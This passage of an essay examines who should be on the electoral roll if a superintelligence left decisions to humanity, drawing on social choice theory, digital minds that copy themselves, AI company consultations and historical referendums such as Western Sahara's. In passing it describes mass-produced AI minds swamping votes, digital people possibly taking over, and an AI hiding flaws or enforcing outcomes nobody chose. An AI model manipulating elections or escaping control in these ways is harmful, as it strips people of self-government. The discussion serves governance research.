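That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the scheme. One could also exclude the 1% from the list, but somebody would have to identify them.

### Three decisions that designers cannot avoid

Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that using it relieves AI designers of less moral responsibility than they might hope, because society has no single ethical view. Before the system starts, the designers have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

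An invented town shows how much each decision can matter. Six adults want an AI to run the local hospital and four do not, so a majority of adults says yes. Changing any one of the three decisions reverses the result:

| What the designers change | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the adults vote as they feel today | 6 | 4 |
| Standing: include three teenagers, all opposed | 6 | 7 |
| Measurement: predict what adults would want if better informed, which turns two supporters into opponents | 4 | 6 |
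| Aggregation: give the four opponents double weight because they care twice as much | 6 | 8 |

Yudkowsky could reply that people's predicted wishes might correct a bad initial choice of whom to count, but the people initially chosen would be the ones correcting it. He wrote in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Baum has the stronger argument on standing, because designers can make the initial list easier to change but cannot avoid choosing it.

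*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), an article on how to choose an AI's values, follows Baum in finding that social choice seems unable to settle any of the three questions. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on the law on people who manage others' affairs, such as trustees, who must be impartial between the people they serve. That law could guide aggregation, but a trustee normally knows who the beneficiaries are.

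Developers already face a small version of the problem when they train chatbots on people's ratings of answers. The raters disagree, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, makes the case for using social choice to handle the disagreement. A better way of combining ratings does not make up for a poor choice of raters, though. If a company hires raters in only two countries, it has decided about standing whether it meant to or not. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, note that developers often combine people's views in this way only implicitly. (This is Kevin Baum, while the three decisions are Seth Baum's.)

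*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) applies social choice theory to collective consent, with funding from a British government agency's project on combining people's preferences about AI safety.

### Voters who can be copied

So far all the voters have been human. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a detailed emulation of a human brain or an AI with experiences and wishes of its own. It is unclear whether any exist yet. If they come to exist and have the same moral status as people, denying them a vote would be hard to justify, but it would be dangerous to give one to each of them.

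The danger is that software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could soon become a huge majority, and that ordinary democratic principles would then give them control of taxes and property. With enough computers, copies of a single mind that doubled in number every day would outnumber living humans after 33 days.

Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". One possible change is to make the original and the copies share a single vote. A woman who made 999 copies of herself would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy.

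Splitting one vote among a person's thousand copies works well on the day she makes them, when they presumably all agree. Twenty years later, one copy may have her own friends, job and politics, and it seems unfair to give her a thousandth of a vote because she was copied instead of born. The sharing rule also does not cover minds that are not copies of an existing voter, so a company could design a million different minds that all support the company.

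Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They suggest that copies from illegal mass production might get less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This is in tension with another of their principles, that how a mind came into existence should not affect its moral status. They answer that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment, and that society needs to remove the incentive to make illegal copies, though the copies could fairly object that they did not break the law.

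Regulating the creation of digital minds seems the better option, since it places the burden on the people making them. But the regulator would then decide who makes up the future electorate. Shulman and Bostrom even consider creating a majority of contented digital minds that want to protect humans. That would be packing the electoral roll, although for a purpose most humans would like, and they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer the minds' consent.

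Yudkowsky's initial group of living humans would exclude purely artificial minds. The rule is less clear for a living woman who has her brain emulated, because she may be counted twice if the emulation is also her.

### Asking a thousand people

AI companies have run real consultations on much smaller questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They chose people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The consultation excluded people outside the United States and anyone under 18.

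In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in a range of countries how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own written rules. It changed some of the rules where people disagreed with them and decided against other changes.

These people were advisers. A random sample of 1,000 can estimate what share of a population holds a view to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20, and the margin is nearly the same for eight billion people as for 300 million. Leaving a particular plumber in Ohio out of the sample therefore matters little, but leaving him off the roll for an Ohio referendum would deprive him of a right.

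A company could promise to obey its sample instead of just listening to it. The list it sampled from would then serve as the electoral roll, since anyone missing from that list would have no chance of a say. An online panel would leave out people without internet access, and a questionnaire in English would leave out most of the world. Sampling would spare the company from counting billions of votes, but the company would still have to decide who was eligible.

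### Strong buy-in from which public?

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised their one-sentence statement (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). It calls for the ban to stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

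The sentence does not specify which public, how strong the buy-in must be or how to measure it. The organisers published a poll at the same time, but it covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Of those polled, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, said that AI developers had not been asking humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did".

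Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the present lack of regulation. Many people might want more regulation and still want superintelligence soon, so the 64% is a better guide to what Americans think of the statement's demand.

The Future of Life Institute soon counted more than 15,000 signatures. These cannot measure public buy-in either, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

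The vagueness is understandable in a petition that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed, and it does little harm while the aim is to stop development. It would matter a great deal if a government adopted the text as law. A company could then cite the sentence and a favourable poll from one country to claim that the public had agreed, and opponents could cite the same sentence to reply that most of humanity had never been asked.

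## What the referendums suggest for a superintelligence's electorate

A superintelligence that left a decision to humanity would need a finished list of voters, which Western Sahara never got. The list would be more than 60,000 times as long as Western Sahara's unfinished one. The historians and lawyers who studied the referendums were not writing about AI, so the suggestions below are this report's inferences, except where a named writer on AI makes the same point. They are drawn from seven cases, which are too few to prove any of them.

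### Who writes the rule, and when

Neither the superintelligence nor its developer should write the rule on who may vote. Bougainville avoided some disputes by having different bodies write and apply its rule, whereas the UN did both in Western Sahara.

The rule also needs to settle the hard cases before anyone can tell which side each decision would help. Morocco and Polisario both changed their attitude once partial results suggested which side the interviews favoured. A superintelligence could probably forecast how every group on earth would vote, so people arguing about whether sixteen-year-olds are mature enough to vote would also know how those votes would affect the result. People should therefore either settle the rule before the system can make such forecasts or keep the forecasts sealed until the roll closes. Bostrom and Shulman argue similarly that partisans in a factual dispute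 who are each sure they are right have reason to back a neutral way of finding out, as long as none of them knows what it will conclude.

But people who write a rule early may not understand what they are ruling on. According to *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. Nobody yet knows what kinds of minds those laws would cover. A sensible early rule would specify how to add a group later, and who decides, instead of closing the list permanently.

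It is harder to say who should write the rule on who may vote. In the four votes that took place, victors in a war or parties whose cooperation the vote needed wrote the rule. Indonesia, Portugal and the United Nations signed the agreement on who could vote in East Timor in 1999, without the East Timorese. For a superintelligence, the equivalent would be an agreement among the governments and companies that control the chips and the models. They would not need the consent of a fisherman in Bangladesh, because he could not block the vote.

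### A cut-off date that does not shut out the young

In a vote of all humanity, nobody can enlarge the electorate by moving people across a border, as Morocco tried in 1991. Births are too slow to help anyone win. Only digital minds could appear in large numbers between the announcement of a vote and polling day, so the cut-off date should fall before the announcement. Baker's 2003 plan did this by counting residence from a day three years earlier.

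A closed roll soon leaves out people who reach voting age after it closes, though. By July 2000 Morocco was complaining that some Saharans had come of age after December 1993 and missed the identification process. It wanted the commission to identify them or at least let them appeal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends MINURSO Mandate Until 31 October* (2000). Worldwide, more than 130 million people turn 18 each year. If a dispute delayed a global vote for three years, a roll of people who were adults at the start would leave out about 400 million new adults.

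One remedy is to let anyone alive on the cut-off date vote if they have turned 18 by polling day, whenever that comes, instead of requiring them to be 18 by the cut-off date. The roll would grow every year, but only with people who were already alive when the parties agreed on it. This would work for 18 years, until adults born after the cut-off date began to ask for a vote.

The remedy fails for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that such minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through 18 years in less than a week. Shulman and Bostrom also expect economic pressure to erase outdated minds and replace them with newer ones. Few of the minds that existed on the cut-off date might survive until polling day, and their owners would have chosen which ones did. A replacement created a day after the cut-off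 date could object, as Youssef could in Western Sahara, that it had no say in when it came into existence.

### Proof for people without papers

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and over half of them are children whose births nobody registered, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. In sub-Saharan Africa about one adult in five has no ID. In Niger the gap between men and women reaches 20 percentage points. A voter roll based on identity papers would therefore favour men over women and rich countries over poor ones. It would also let governments shape the vote, since they issue the papers. Moroccan officials had much the same power when they handed out application forms in Laayoune.

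A worldwide voter roll would require less proof than the one in Western Sahara, because applicants would not have to show where their fathers were born. Officials would need to know only that an applicant was human, old enough and not already on the list. Fingerprints could deal with double registration, and neighbours could vouch for an applicant's age, much as they confirmed residence in Bougainville. No single witness should be able to block a claim, as each sheikh in Western Sahara could when an applicant had no papers.

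People under a hostile government would also need a way to register without having to get past its police. A superintelligence could perhaps reach them directly, but it would then hold the fingerprints and whereabouts of everyone on earth, including people in hiding, and a hostile government would want to steal that list. Some people would be right to stay off it, as some Bougainvilleans living illegally in Solomon Islands may have done.

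Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to requiring digital minds to pass any test of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because no candidate could satisfy every reasonable sceptic. They would look instead for a sense of justice and an ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life, both of which show in behaviour. They do not think present systems have these powers, and they expect that future ones would most likely get them through deliberate design. If they are right, a company that wanted votes could design minds to meet this standard.

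### Appeals that end

In October 2000 the UN's fallback plan was to start hearing the Western Sahara appeals "without regard as to how long it might take to complete them", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends MINURSO Mandate Until 28 February 2001* (2000). If one adult in a hundred worldwide appealed, hearings at the UN commission's fastest interviewing pace would take almost 500 years. A superintelligence would surely be quicker, but it would be judging appeals against its own voter list.

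In Bougainville, officials checked provisional votes after polling, which suggests a way to keep eligibility disputes from delaying a vote. A global vote could go further and announce a result as soon as the undecided votes could no longer change it. If one side leads by 170 million and 58 million provisional votes remain, the hearings cannot change the outcome. Panels of people could then take their time over the appeals, because the result would already have been announced.

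This assumes that people appeal in order to affect the result, but many would appeal for other reasons. When the commission refused a Sahrawi applicant, it told him, in effect, that the United Nations did not believe he was Sahrawi. He deserved a hearing and a reason even if his vote could not change the result. Provisional votes also help only with mistakes about individuals. Hearings cannot settle a claim made on behalf of all sixteen-year-olds, because that claim disputes the rule itself.

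### What happens in the meantime

Morocco governed most of Western Sahara throughout the dispute and still did when the UN mission's mandate ended in 2026. A superintelligence instructed to wait for an agreed roll would give the same advantage to whoever already controlled the system. A company that could use the system as it liked until the roll was complete would have a reason to keep disputing the roll.

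The agreement could include two protections. It could set a date on which the vote goes ahead with the best list available. New Caledonia's 1998 vote to approve the Nouméa Accord went ahead this way while final appeals were pending. The agreement could also bar everyone, including the developer, from acting on the disputed question until the vote.

But a pause also benefits some parties. If the question is whether to release a treatment for ageing, people die every week the argument continues, and opponents of the treatment get what they want for as long as they can prolong it. Peru wanted to stop the vote in Tacna and Arica even though Chile held the territory. No default is neutral, so the best one is whichever appeals least to the parties most able to cause a delay. Often that would mean letting the system continue work that hardly anyone disputes while it holds off on irreversible steps.

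### A vote of all adults

Suppose humanity votes on whether anyone may create digital minds without a licence, and everyone aged 18 or over on polling day is eligible. The UN projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) put the world's population at 8,232 million in 2025. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives 2,409 million people under 18, which leaves 5,823 million adults. On the World Bank's figures, up to about 400 million of them have no official ID. If officials require ID, the first roll could have as few as about 5,423 million names.

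At a turnout of 80%, about 4,338 million people vote. If the No side wins by 52% to 48%, it leads by 174 million votes. Unregistered adults and adolescents might then claim they should have had a vote. The table applies the margin test, assuming these people would also have turned out at 80%. It shows the share of their votes that the losing side would need to reverse the result, for three margins.

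| Group | Millions of people | If the result was 51–49 | If it was 52–48 | If it was 55–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered adults | 400 | 64% | 77% | Impossible |
| Ages 15 to 17 | 401 | 64% | 77% | Impossible |
| Ages 10 to 17 | 1,088 | 55% | 60% | 75% |

The unregistered adults and the older teenagers are almost equal in number, so they could affect a result about equally. But the adults qualified under the existing rule and lost their vote only because of the proof officials demanded, whereas the teenagers would need a new rule. The adults also live in many countries and probably have little in common politically, so 77% of them seem unlikely to vote the same way, though 77% of the teenagers might on a question about new technology. Admitting everyone aged ten or over would matter most, because a 60% majority among them would be enough to change the result.

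Digital minds pose a different problem, since copies of one mind would presumably all vote, and vote the same way. About 174 million of them would cancel the No side's lead. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be 268 million after 28 days, more than enough. If No had won by a much wider margin, 55% to 45%, the copies would have needed 29 days, only one more.

A cut-off date would exclude copies made for the vote, but not 200 million copies that a company had been using as office workers for years. A rule that copies share one vote would deal with those, if officials could count them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is any clear number of persons in a system that can copy itself and merge the copies. Officials would also have to look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports whether anyone is breaking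 the law and discards everything else it has seen.

The claim behind these votes deserves serious consideration. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She is subject to laws and social rules but cannot vote or own property, and the company that runs her does not let her develop political views in case they annoy customers. If everyone subject to the laws should have a say in them, Emma has as strong a claim to a vote as Youssef does.

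One could protect Emma without giving her a vote. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warn that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over. Human voters might not support even these rights. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 30% of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. If living humans decided about Emma, as Yudkowsky would have them decide about chimpanzees, she would probably not get a vote, unless learning and reflection changed their minds as much as he hopes.

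### If nearly everyone agrees, or can vote again

A large enough majority makes most disputes about the roll irrelevant to the result, as in Bougainville. If No won the global vote by 90% to 10%, its lead would be about 3.47 billion votes. Even if every unregistered adult and every child on earth voted Yes, No would still win. A system that acted only on majorities this large could safely ignore most disputes about which humans to count.

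A superintelligence could not ignore copies even if No won by 99% to 1%, because the doubling copies would outnumber No's lead after 32 days. Near-unanimity may also result from who is on the electoral roll. Humans might agree almost unanimously that people can own digital minds, but the size of that majority would not show whether the minds should have had a vote. And if the superintelligence requires 90% for any change, most proposals will fail, which favors anyone content with the status quo.

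The other reply is that a bad roll does less harm if people can reverse the decision. A girl of sixteen who misses one vote can take part in the next. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly any that could remove the will to undo them. This is good advice, and it would make mistakes in the first roll matter much less. But some decisions change the electorate for the vote that might reverse them. If Yes won and people created a billion digital minds, restoring the old situation would mean erasing those minds, and they would want a say in that decision.

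### Where the comparison fails

A superintelligence could interview everybody at once, so it would not need five years to identify voters. That speed would have helped in Western Sahara in the 1990s, but it would not have saved Baker's 2003 plan, which failed because of a dispute over the options on the ballot, not over who could vote.

Enforcement is a bigger difference. The UN had no way to make the loser comply, and its mission had only about 200 staff and observers left when its mandate expired, according to Radio Generation's *UN mission closes as Western Sahara's independence referendum remains unfulfilled* (2026). A superintelligence might be able to enforce any result, which would leave a party little to gain by blocking the vote. It could also enforce a result that nobody had chosen. Bostrom and Shulman imagine rivals jointly building an AI that both can inspect to enforce a treaty,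 but they point out that this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. They also think AI may be much better at enforcing agreements than at helping people reach them, which matters here because people have to agree on the roll before they can vote.

A superintelligence might not need an ordinary electoral roll. If it could estimate what people want, nobody would have to register, find their papers or travel to a polling place, but it would still have to know whose wishes to estimate. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on each law according to its owner's preferences, so who gets an agent depends on who is a citizen. Losers would also find estimates harder to check than ballots. Scrutineers in Bougainville could watch the count, but a voter who doubted the system's estimate of her wishes could only say it was wrong, and the system might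 answer that she would agree if she knew more.

A global vote would also have no outsiders to run it, since everyone on Earth would be a party to it. Norway and Sweden could help run the vote in Schleswig because neither stood to gain or lose the land. The losers of a global vote would also have nowhere to go, whereas a German in Aabenraa who could not bear to live in Denmark could move south. This is a reason to put fewer questions to the whole world and to let different places decide differently where they can. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly ask whether humans and digital minds should share one constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples.

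The referendums also cannot show who ought to count. Both parties in Western Sahara accepted that Moroccan settlers would not vote, so a voter roll without Youssef could have satisfied both. Similarly, every human might accept a global vote as fair even if Emma had no say in it.
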